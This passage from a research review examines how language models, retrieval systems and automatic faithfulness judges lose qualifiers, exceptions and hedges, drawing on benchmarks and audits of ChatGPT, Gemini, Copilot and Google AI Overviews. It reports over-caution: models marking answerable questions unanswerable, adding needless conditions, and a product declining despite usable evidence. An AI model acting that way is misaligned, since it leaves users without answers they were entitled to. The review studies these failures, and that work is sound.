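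| Gemma 4 31B | 47.2% | 34.6% | 12.7 |

Haiku was about 11 points better than the others at finding the answer but no better when conditions also counted. All three joint scores are close to the 35.0% that FiD reached five years earlier by ignoring conditions. Models may still have improved, because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently from the annotators', and FiD had learned their wording. With partial credit for shared words, Haiku's answer score rises to 65.8%, but it still falls to 40.2% when conditions count.

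Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong. One question asks who could accompany Lucy to a grievance meeting, *other than* a colleague or trade union representative, if her employer's policy allows it. The correct answer is a family member or a Citizens Advice worker. But the reference answer also lists the two people the question excludes, and it makes the Citizens Advice worker conditional on a policy that the question already assumes. Under the official formula, a perfect answer would score 50% for the answer alone and 25% when conditions are also scored. For another question, about whether a company can make redundancies without consultation, the reference answer is an unconditional "yes", although the document advises employers always to consult. Xiao and Cai read only selected cases, so they can't estimate how common such errors are.

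They also found that the official scoring program ignores questions for which a model submits no usable answer. Gemma gave no usable answer to 53 questions, and the program gave it 58.0% for answers instead of 47.2%. Published scores on this benchmark may therefore be too high if the model left questions out.

### Adding conditions that do not apply

Some of Haiku's 24-point loss must come from conditions it added to answers that the reference treats as unconditional. Only 63 of the 285 questions (22.1%) have conditional answers, so Haiku would have lost 22.1 points if it had answered all 63 correctly but received no credit for their conditions. If it answered conditional questions correctly as often as the others, they account for at most 13 points (0.221 × 58.6), which leaves at least 11 for added conditions. Some of those additions may have been right, given the faults in the reference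 answers.

Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2021. When they made one system more likely to list conditions, its joint score on conditional questions rose from 3.1% to 5.9%, but its overall score fell sharply because it added conditions to questions that needed none.

A benchmark can also reward needless conditions. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), which tests ambiguous questions, scores conditions and answers separately and reports that models often miss crucial context. In one example, it faults a model for answering "Who wrote Hamlet?" without mentioning alternative theories of authorship, though most people who ask that question would be better served by the name alone.

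The most extreme form of over-caution is declining to answer. Of Xiao and Cai's 285 questions, 14 have no answer in the document. Luna marked 17 as unanswerable and Gemma marked 16, so Luna must have declined at least three questions that have a reference answer, and Gemma at least two. Haiku marked only nine, so it answered at least five that the document doesn't answer.

### Exceptions to exceptions

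Legal and insurance rules often include an exception that itself has an exception. For example, a council might refuse a heating grant to people in care homes unless they pay their own heating bills. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on such rules with the full text supplied, so the models didn't have to search for the exception. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule-checking system that competed in the same test.

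In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases about invented rules for certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. It rejected something that qualified each time, so the errors weren't random. When they changed the prompt to tell the model to consider each exemption independently, false rejections fell from seven to four, but the change introduced 20 false approvals and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. By April, the model with the original prompt was wrong on only 1.5% of the cases, although its name had not changed. These particular failures may therefore be out of date, but the prompt test shows that correcting for missed exceptions can make a model apply exceptions where they don't belong.

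Both errors were rarer in *ContextAdapt* (2026), which includes questions about exceptions to professional rules. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models failed to apply an exception whose conditions were met, and in 1.3% they applied one whose conditions were not met.

### How retrieval loses an exception

Many assistants search a document for a few relevant passages and give the model only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a 70-year-old asks about the grant. The council's rule is in section 2 of a long guide, and section 9 contains the sentence "Section 2 does not apply to residents of a care home."

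1. A program cuts the guide into passages, so the rule and the exception end up in different ones.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system converts the question in the same way and picks the most similar passages. The rule mentions the grant and an age, so it ranks high. The exception mentions neither and ranks low.
4. The language model receives the rule alone and answers, "Yes, if you live in the county."

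The answer matches the passage but misses an exception found elsewhere in the guide. Nothing in the passage shows that the exception exists, so a better language model would probably make the same mistake. *StrucChunk* (2026), a study of legal retrieval, goes further, arguing that no model can answer correctly without the relevant provision. A model could still guess correctly or warn that other sections might matter, but it could not state the exception from the passage alone.

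Exceptions in real legal texts can be hard to find. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for legal search, includes a Danish provision that reads, in translation, "For employees covered by § 2, no. 3, subsection 1, no. 2, does not apply." The neighbouring subsection sets the amounts of a special pay supplement. An employee who asks about the supplement is unlikely to use any of the words in the exception, and the exception can't be understood without the provisions it cites.

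Splitting the text more carefully helps only partly. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compares fixed-length passages, which ignore the boundaries between legal provisions, with passages that follow subsections or sentences. But splitting at every sentence can also separate a rule from an exception in the next sentence. The study's scoring would not reveal this because it traces each passage back to its section of the code, so retrieving only the sentence with the rule would count as finding the whole section.

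The problem grows with the number of provisions an answer needs. If a system has an independent 90% chance of finding each provision, it finds all of them 73% of the time when an answer needs three, and only 53% of the time when it needs six. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, built a benchmark of 231 questions about Korean research funding, where a law may set an obligation, a decree its conditions and a notice the amounts. Their system follows the citations between provisions instead of relying on similarity alone, and they report that it finds more of the required articles. To find exceptions, a system also has to follow citations backwards, from a rule to the provisions that cite it, because the rule may not cite its exceptions even though they usually cite the rule.

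Another approach is to extract the conditions before anyone asks a question. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn documents into a network of short statements, including conditions and exceptions, then searches this network together with the original passages. It reports better results than ordinary retrieval on ConditionalQA with GPT-4o and three older models. But the extraction can change a rule. In one of the paper's examples, a guardian needs the parents' consent, and the parents can delegate consent to a court. The system is supposed to infer that the *guardian* can delegate consent to the court, which doesn't follow.

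### Separating search errors from reading errors

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested how much retrieval contributes to errors by asking models the same questions about credit card agreements with and without it. Models calculated the right amount, to within 0.2%, for 75.5% of questions when they had the full agreement and for 72.9% when they had eight retrieved passages of up to 900 tokens each. An inspection of the errors suggested that missing context explained most of the drop. Even with the full agreement, though, the models got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. These questions required calculation, so the result may not hold for eligibility questions that depend on a single exception far away in the document.

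*Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) compares searches of all documents, only the correct document, and only the correct pages. If performance improves when the search is limited to the correct document, the system had trouble finding that document. If it improves when the search is limited to the correct pages, the system had the document but missed the right part. To isolate a lost exception, a test could give the model the rule alone, then the rule with its exception, and then the whole document. Errors that disappear when the exception is added come from retrieval. If they return with the whole document, that suggests the model overlooks the exception among other text.

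Models often make mistakes even when they are given the right text. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), a test of American legal citation, access to the governing rules did not reliably make a model follow them. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gave models the correct medical article for questions about patients whom standard guidelines don't cover, and they still made many errors. For four leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 40% of those errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question, such as recommending several treatments when the question called for one. These were not search errors, and it isn't clear that they came from losing a condition.

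Clinical guidelines need a more specific test because a recommendation may apply only to patients of a certain age or at a certain stage of disease. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on 32,155 recommendations. Models detected the relevant guideline more often on the 6,632 recommendations the benchmark classes as critical to safety than on the full set, but most were slightly worse at identifying the guideline's title. Neither score measures whether the models' advice kept the recommendation's conditions.

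A system that retrieves too little can also refuse to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial products, found that CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times to answer questions that were not among the test's deliberate knowledge gaps. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no citations. The study classes the other 31 as over-caution because the system had usable evidence. But the search may have returned a rule without its exception, in which case declining or asking for more information could have been the right response.

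## Whether automatic faithfulness checks notice lost qualifiers

A company that produces thousands of summaries a day can't have someone compare each one with its source, so software does most of the checking. This software can miss a lost qualifier in two ways. It may fail to flag a sentence that is too strong, such as one that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". It may also miss an omitted exception, because the summary may contain no sentence that looks wrong.

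One kind of check uses an entailment model, usually a fairly small one trained on pairs of texts labelled "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral". It compares a summary sentence with the source and gives a probability for each label. If the source neither supports the sentence nor rules it out, "neutral" should get the highest probability. The other kind uses a judge model, a general language model with a prompt describing the errors to look for, so the prompt partly determines which errors it flags. Both kinds are meant to do more than similarity measures such as BERTScore, which barely changed when clinical summaries lost their hedges.

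### From sentence scores to one score

Most summaries have several sentences, so a check has to combine the sentences' scores. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) evaluates 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical-trial records, written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for healthcare providers, patients and payers. An entailment model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence. Williams calculated each summary's average probability and the share of its sentences that scored above 0.5.

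Suppose a summary of a radiology report has four sentences. Three are faithful and score 0.9 each. The fourth changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and scores 0.3. The average is 0.75 and the share above 0.5 is 75%, and either figure would make the summary look fairly good. The summary would fail if it were judged by its lowest score. If the fourth sentence scored 0.6, perhaps because it shares most of its words with the source, the share above 0.5 would be 100%, the same as if the hedge had been kept.

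One annotator marked 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The lowest marks, averaging 1.55, were for unsupported claims, which go beyond the trial's data. The average entailment probability had a correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's marks as a whole (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53), but almost none with the marks for unsupported claims (−0.06). The other automatic scores did no better on unsupported claims.

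Williams suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a good entailment model would class such a claim as neutral, so this would be a fault in the model rather than a limit of the method. Scores were also very low overall, with GPT-4o's summaries averaging an entailment probability of 0.16, so on average no more than 32% of a summary's sentences can have scored above 0.5. The annotator rated the handling of statistics 2.73 out of 3, which suggests that the entailment model also gave low scores to many faithful sentences.

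When Williams gave the three models related research abstracts, the average entailment probability rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). The rise is statistically significant, but it isn't evidence that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims, because the score doesn't track them.

### Human labels that forgive one bad sentence

Developers usually test a faithfulness check by comparing its scores with human labels. The usual definition counts a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tests whether annotators apply this rule, using four benchmarks in which each summary has a single label. Five open models judged every sentence separately. The paper measures how well the human labels correlate with each summary's lowest sentence score, which corresponds to the rule, and with its average sentence score. The table gives the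 correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Correlation with lowest score | Correlation with average score | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models rejected a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% |

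The average matched the human labels better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrong verdict can change the lowest score from 1 to 0 but moves the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore had an annotator label 492 sentences by hand. The models' error rates reached 29%, which the researchers calculated was too low to explain the result. An annotator also rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labeled "faithful". Of these, 61 were unfaithful, with errors that included overstatement and wrong attribution.

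A check that scores the pneumonia summary at 75% may therefore match human labels better than one that fails it. Choosing the check that best matches human labels could mean choosing one that penalizes a single lost hedge too little.

### What the judge model has to work with

Many general-purpose judges receive the user's request and the answer but not the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges the same texts with and without the source. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. One would expect judges to need the source to detect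 lost hedges, because a judge that sees only "The patient has pneumonia" cannot tell that the radiologist wrote "possible".

A correct reference summary is a poor substitute for the source when checking faithfulness. On news articles, a judge given only a reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 56.5% when it had neither the reference summary nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge may have treated details missing from the reference summary as errors.

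Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims being checked kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. Using a shorter excerpt would save money, but the excerpt could omit an exception, just as retrieval can omit one from the text given to the model that writes the answer.

The accuracy of entailment models depends heavily on how closely a text follows its source's wording. When answers stayed close to their sources, a check built from a small entailment model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a judge model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the check's balanced accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to chance.

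### A rule without its exception

Even a perfect verdict on every sentence can miss an omission. Suppose a medicine leaflet contains this text:

> Adults can take up to eight tablets a day. Adults with liver disease must not take more than four. Keep the tablets dry.

Summary A gives the first and third sentences. Summary B gives the first and second. A score based only on what each summary contains is

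supported sentences / sentences in the summary = 2/2 = 100%

for both. Strictly, the leaflet as a whole does not entail A's unrestricted rule for adults, because the second sentence limits it. But the rule appears word for word in the leaflet, so a check that looks for a supporting passage will find one.

A second score asks how much of the required content each summary includes. If all three sentences are required, this gives

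required facts in the summary / required facts = 2/3 = 67%

for both again. Yet A could lead someone with liver disease to take twice the safe dose, while B only leaves out how to store the tablets. To separate them, someone has to decide how much each fact matters. If each dose limit counts three times as much as the storage advice, A scores 4/7, or 57%, and B scores 6/7, or 86%.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

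The largest test of this problem concerns AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of scribes' errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models can find these omissions.

They first compared clinicians' notes with the transcripts to see whether the notes could serve as the correct answers. All 98 notes contained at least one material discrepancy. Missing facts were the most common kind, followed by errors and then "hardened uncertainty". In one example of the last kind, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A developer who used such notes as the standard would therefore train a check to accept lost hedges.

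Fox and colleagues instead extracted the facts from each transcript, corrected the note to match, and then introduced one error at a time. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed verification. The final test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 intact notes.

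Eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT model, scored the notes. They scored the flawed note below its intact version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

Fox and colleagues also tested a judge that their company uses in production. Its prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". They compared this prompt with two others, one without the line and one with an instruction to report omissions.

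| Prompt | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Flawed note scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 16.4% | 12.1% | 51.8% |
| Exclusion deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 55.6% |

Deleting the exclusion didn't help, so it can't have been the main reason the judge missed omissions. A direct instruction helped, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions. If 30 of 100 notes had an omission, the judge with the best prompt would flag about eight of those and about eight of the 70 intact notes, so about half of its warnings would be false.

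Other changes mostly made the judges more or less likely to flag any note. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones. Fox and colleagues say judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point to.

Fox and colleagues succeeded by listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note, which they did in two ways. In the first, a model listed the facts without seeing the note, an audit graded their importance, and a judge marked each fact as present or absent. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. In the second, a single prompt told the model to go through the same steps and score the note, and any score below 10 out of 10 counted as a warning. An automatic optimiser had written this prompt, which became useful only when the model was allowed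 to reason at greater length.

| Method | All omissions found | Critical omissions found | Intact notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The first method found about as many omissions as the deployed judge did with its best prompt, but raised less than a quarter as many false alarms. In the example of 100 notes, it would give about seven correct warnings and two false ones. It also identifies the missing fact, whereas the single prompt gives only a score.

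In a subset of the notes, a simple judge scored the flawed version lower 57.0% of the time. Adding the list of facts to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 63.4%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%, so the list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit. Intact notes had an average coverage score of 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. In the same subset, flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

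Both methods almost always missed the loss of a main statement when a restatement remained elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The first method flagged none of 57 such notes and the second flagged four. Some of these notes may be good enough for someone who reads the whole text. The first method's coverage score was also worse than the simple judges at detecting additions and alterations, so it would need to be paired with a faithfulness check.

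The figures also depend on the notes and the judge. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong, though some of those notes may have had real gaps that the review missed. With a new cut-off, the single prompt found 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A Gemini judge with a simple prompt did better than any of the simple GPT judges, finding 19% to 20.5% of omissions with few false alarms, so the failure to notice omissions is partly specific to the model.

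Checking a note against a list of facts can catch a lost qualifier only if the list includes the qualifier. If the entry is "pneumonia", a note that has dropped "possible" will pass. If the entry is "possible pneumonia", the judge still has to notice that the note omits "possible".

### Changing the source to find an omission

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing a fact in the source and using a language model to calculate how probable the summary is before and after the change. The probability should fall if the summary contains the original fact and stay largely the same if the summary omits it.

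Let *S* be a summary of *T* tokens, *X* the source and *X′* the source with one fact changed. The average log-probability of the summary is

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *X*, earlier tokens of *S*),

and the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X′*).

For example, *X* might state that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, and *X′* that nearly two thirds did. If a summary contains "three quarters", Δ should be large. A value near zero suggests that the summary left the figure out. The method averages Δ over up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

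Karkehabadi and colleagues tested a method for detecting omissions on 80 pairs of summaries from a meeting dataset. One summary in each pair included a target fact and the other omitted it. The targets included 24 qualifications, 24 reasons for decisions and 20 quantities. With four open models, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. The best check that used only the texts, an entailment model, scored 0.640.

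Two controls support the idea. The score fell to between 0.53 and 0.55 when Karkehabadi and colleagues used changes meant for other facts, and to about 0.5, which is chance, when they deleted unrelated text. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made the summary less probable. After they subtracted this effect, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the entailment model's. Much of the original advantage seems to come from shared wording.

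The method might be good at detecting lost hedges. If the source has "may fund" and the summary has "will fund", changing the source to "will fund" should make the summary more probable, giving a negative Δ. But someone has to choose the fact to test in advance, so the method can't find a lost qualifier that nobody thought to look for.

### Checks aimed at qualifiers

Another option is to ask a judge model about qualifiers directly. The checklist for summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) has 30 questions in five groups. The six in the "Certainty Calibration" group cover:

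- uncertain claims that the summary states as definite
- words such as "proves" that add confidence
- changes in probability, such as from "possible" to "likely"
- missing hedges, such as "may" or "suggests"
- changes in who made a claim
- hypotheses or preliminary findings that have become established facts.

The judge answers each question with a rating from 1 to 10, and a program averages the ratings within each group. A small neural network, trained on English examples with human labels, then turns the five averages into a verdict. If only the rating for missing hedges changed from 1 to 10, its group's average would move by just 1.5 points. But in practice a lost hedge should affect more than one rating, because at least seven of the 30 questions concern uncertain claims presented as certain. Only one question, in a different group, is directly about missing exceptions.

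On summaries in eight languages other than English, the checklist reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with a large Qwen3 model, compared with 70.1% when the same model gave a verdict without it. Sheth and colleagues measured agreement with an overall faithfulness label, so the gain doesn't show that the checklist's certainty questions detect lost hedges. Belem and colleagues' judge measures certainty more directly, but it compares one pair of texts at a time and doesn't search a document for missing conditions.

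*From Tokens to Semantics* uses harder material: synthetic finance articles meant to provoke ten types of error, including omitted qualifiers and overgeneralisation. To provoke overgeneralisation, the instructions for the articles call for narrow claims, such as a 12% rise in the use of digital advice among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter. A summary that reports a 12% rise without those limits counts as wrong. The judge, GPT-4.1, is given the article, a list of its key facts and a definition of each error type. It assesses every summary twice, and an error counts if it is found either time.

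These verdicts served to test checks that work without the source. One such check generates ten summaries of the same article and looks for disagreement between them, on the theory that details a model invents will vary. For 99% of the finance articles with a faulty summary, all ten versions had nearly the same meaning, leaving no disagreement to detect. With GPT-5.4, the standard version of this check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A finer measure of how much the summaries differed reached 0.75. These results cover all ten error types together, but lost hedges are an obvious weakness for the method, because a model may change "may acquire" to "will acquire" in all ten summaries.

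### What public leaderboards count

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, gives a model a long document and a request to answer using only that document. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then check whether the document fully supports the rest. For its leaderboard, the company Vectara has models summarise documents and uses a classifier it trained to estimate how well each document supports its summary.

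Under either rule, "pneumonia" in place of "possible pneumonia" is an unsupported claim and should lower the score if the judge or classifier detects it. A missing exception is less likely to count, because neither test compares the output with a list of what it should have included. The disqualification step in FACTS Grounding might catch an answer that leaves out most of what the user asked for, but probably not one that leaves out a single "unless". The main scores also combine all kinds of unsupported claims, so a model could move up either ranking by inventing fewer names and figures while dropping as many hedges as before.

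Other tests check claims against outside knowledge as well as the source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, argue that checking only against the source is unfair to human writers, who often add accurate background. On science news, human summaries scored below the average for five recent models when checked only against the source, but their scores recovered once the checks could use outside evidence. But outside evidence can also hide a lost hedge, because a claim that later trials have confirmed would pass even if the source had only suggested it.

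## Deployed assistants and their readers

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a chosen text and a fixed task. When people use ChatGPT or Google, they type a question and the product finds its own sources. Auditors have checked thousands of these answers, but the error rates they report combine many kinds of mistake, and a lost qualifier may be counted under several headings or not at all.

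### News answers rated by journalists

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

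The assistants answered in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues". An inaccuracy, for example, was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
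|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Too little context for a non-expert | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion stated as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Sourcing contributed most to the overall 45%. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, so it could fail even if it kept every qualifier. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers.

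The report's examples include lost limits under at least three of these headings. In one context error, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Omitting this limit reduced the share from 86% to 11%, so the answer greatly understated the finding.

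Copilot presented an opinion from an interview with a politician as fact when it told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The BBC reported an accuracy error in which Gemini changed the scope of a new law. Gemini said that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the law banned only their sale and supply.

Another answer kept a hedge but left out the probability and the upper limit that made the forecast useful. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey forecast a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE stated only that the agency had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. A program that checked only for hedging words such as "could" would have passed this answer.

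The context category also includes missing background that doesn't qualify any particular claim. For example, Copilot answered a question about the recovery of a sunken yacht without mentioning the death of a diver, which had delayed the work. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot had the most context problems because its answers were the shortest.

Between 14% and 20% of answers had a context problem, an opinion stated as fact, or both. The published counts give only a range because some answers had both problems. The share that lost a qualifier could be lower, because much of the missing context was background information, or higher, because journalists recorded some lost qualifiers as inaccuracies or sourcing problems.

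The share of answers rated as having a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%, and for opinion stated as fact it ranged from 1% to 17%. Differences in language and available sources may explain part of this, but some raters may also have been stricter than others, and the report gives no measure of agreement between them. Project teams reviewed the issues that journalists had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms more reliably than it would find missed errors.

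### Improvement between the two BBC rounds

The BBC had run a smaller audit on answers from December 2024. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, more than half of the answers had significant issues, and almost a fifth of those that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. The later report compares 362 answers from that first round with 237 that BBC journalists rated in the second round.

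| Significant issues, BBC answers only | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion stated as fact | 12% | 3% |

The two categories closest to lost qualifiers improved the most in relative terms. The smaller drop in accuracy problems could be due to chance with samples of this size. The second round may also have been easier, because the organisers had to choose questions further in advance and so included fewer developing stories.

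All these rates describe products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the October 2025 figures.

Several broadcasters also complained that the assistants sounded too sure of themselves. A BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the first round. A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists "over-confident tone" as a separate error type, but the journalists' rating form had no question about it, so the audit has examples of excessive certainty but no measure of how often it occurred.

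### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short generated answers above the search results, with links to sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked them by splitting each one into small claims, the method FActScore made common. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of these produced an overview. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast extracted the claims and compared them with the text of the cited pages. It gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

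| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels account for 11.0% of claims. Since a typical overview contained 12 claims, 58% of the overviews had at least one such claim. The label "omitted" means that the claim is missing from the sources, not that the overview left something out.

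The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms because the pages had changed before the program read them.

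The 11% also cannot be read as a rate of lost qualifiers, partly because of the instructions Grok was given for extracting claims. Grok was to skip statements that were "generic, normative, speculative, promotional, advisory, subjective" or otherwise hard to verify, such as "The company may benefit in the future". It was to keep attributions, such as "John Smith said", when these were part of the meaning. But if an overview turned a trial result into a generic statement, or strengthened "might" to "probably", Grok might not extract the sentence, and the change would then go unchecked.

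A second problem is that no label is specifically for claims that are broader or more certain than their source. One of the examples of "vague" is the claim that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and a usual length of about three and a half hours. The overview presented a reasonable guess as a schedule, but "vague" claims count as supported. Counting them as errors would raise the total to 15.4%, though many may be harmless.

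Two people checked the extraction on 100 overviews. Of the 1,379 extracted claims, 24 were faulty, but none of those misrepresented the overview. Grok had also missed 273 facts, about one in six. In a separate check of 100 labels, 20 of each kind, the human verdict matched Grok's 98 times. These results suggest that the 11% is a fairly reliable figure for what Xu and colleagues set out to measure.

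The sample also contained few claims of the kind where qualifiers matter most. Just over half of the searches were about sport, and many of the claims must have resembled those in the paper's sample overview, which gives dates, places and television channels for the American football draft. Only 74 overviews were about health. In those, 94.8% of claims were supported, which is better than average, though omitting an exception would not have counted against them.

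In another audit, the AI company Oumi reported that cited sources supported only 67% of 4,876 claims in overviews produced with Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Most of the unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 89%, but they used different questions and checking methods, which could explain much of the gap. Like their rate, Oumi's doesn't separate lost qualifiers from other unsupported details.

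*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* comes closer to the subject. It covers 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, and its criteria include whether an answer contains medical safeguards. That criterion does not measure whether qualifications are preserved, since an answer could include a general warning and still omit the condition on which its advice depends.

### How different readers interpret a generic

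An audit compares an answer with its source, but two people can read the same answer differently, especially if it contains generics. *Generics in science communication* compares how 192 laypeople, 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees (mostly psychologists or biomedical researchers), and two language models judged scientific conclusions. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each supplied 50 sets of ratings, which were analysed like those of human participants.

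The survey used 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written in three ways. For example, participants might read that statins "reduce", "reduced" or "might reduce" the risk of heart problems. Some hedged versions began with "the study suggests that" instead of using "might". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a scale from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"). They also rated its credibility and what the paper calls its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it in their thinking.

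The table shows how far ratings of the generic versions differed from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

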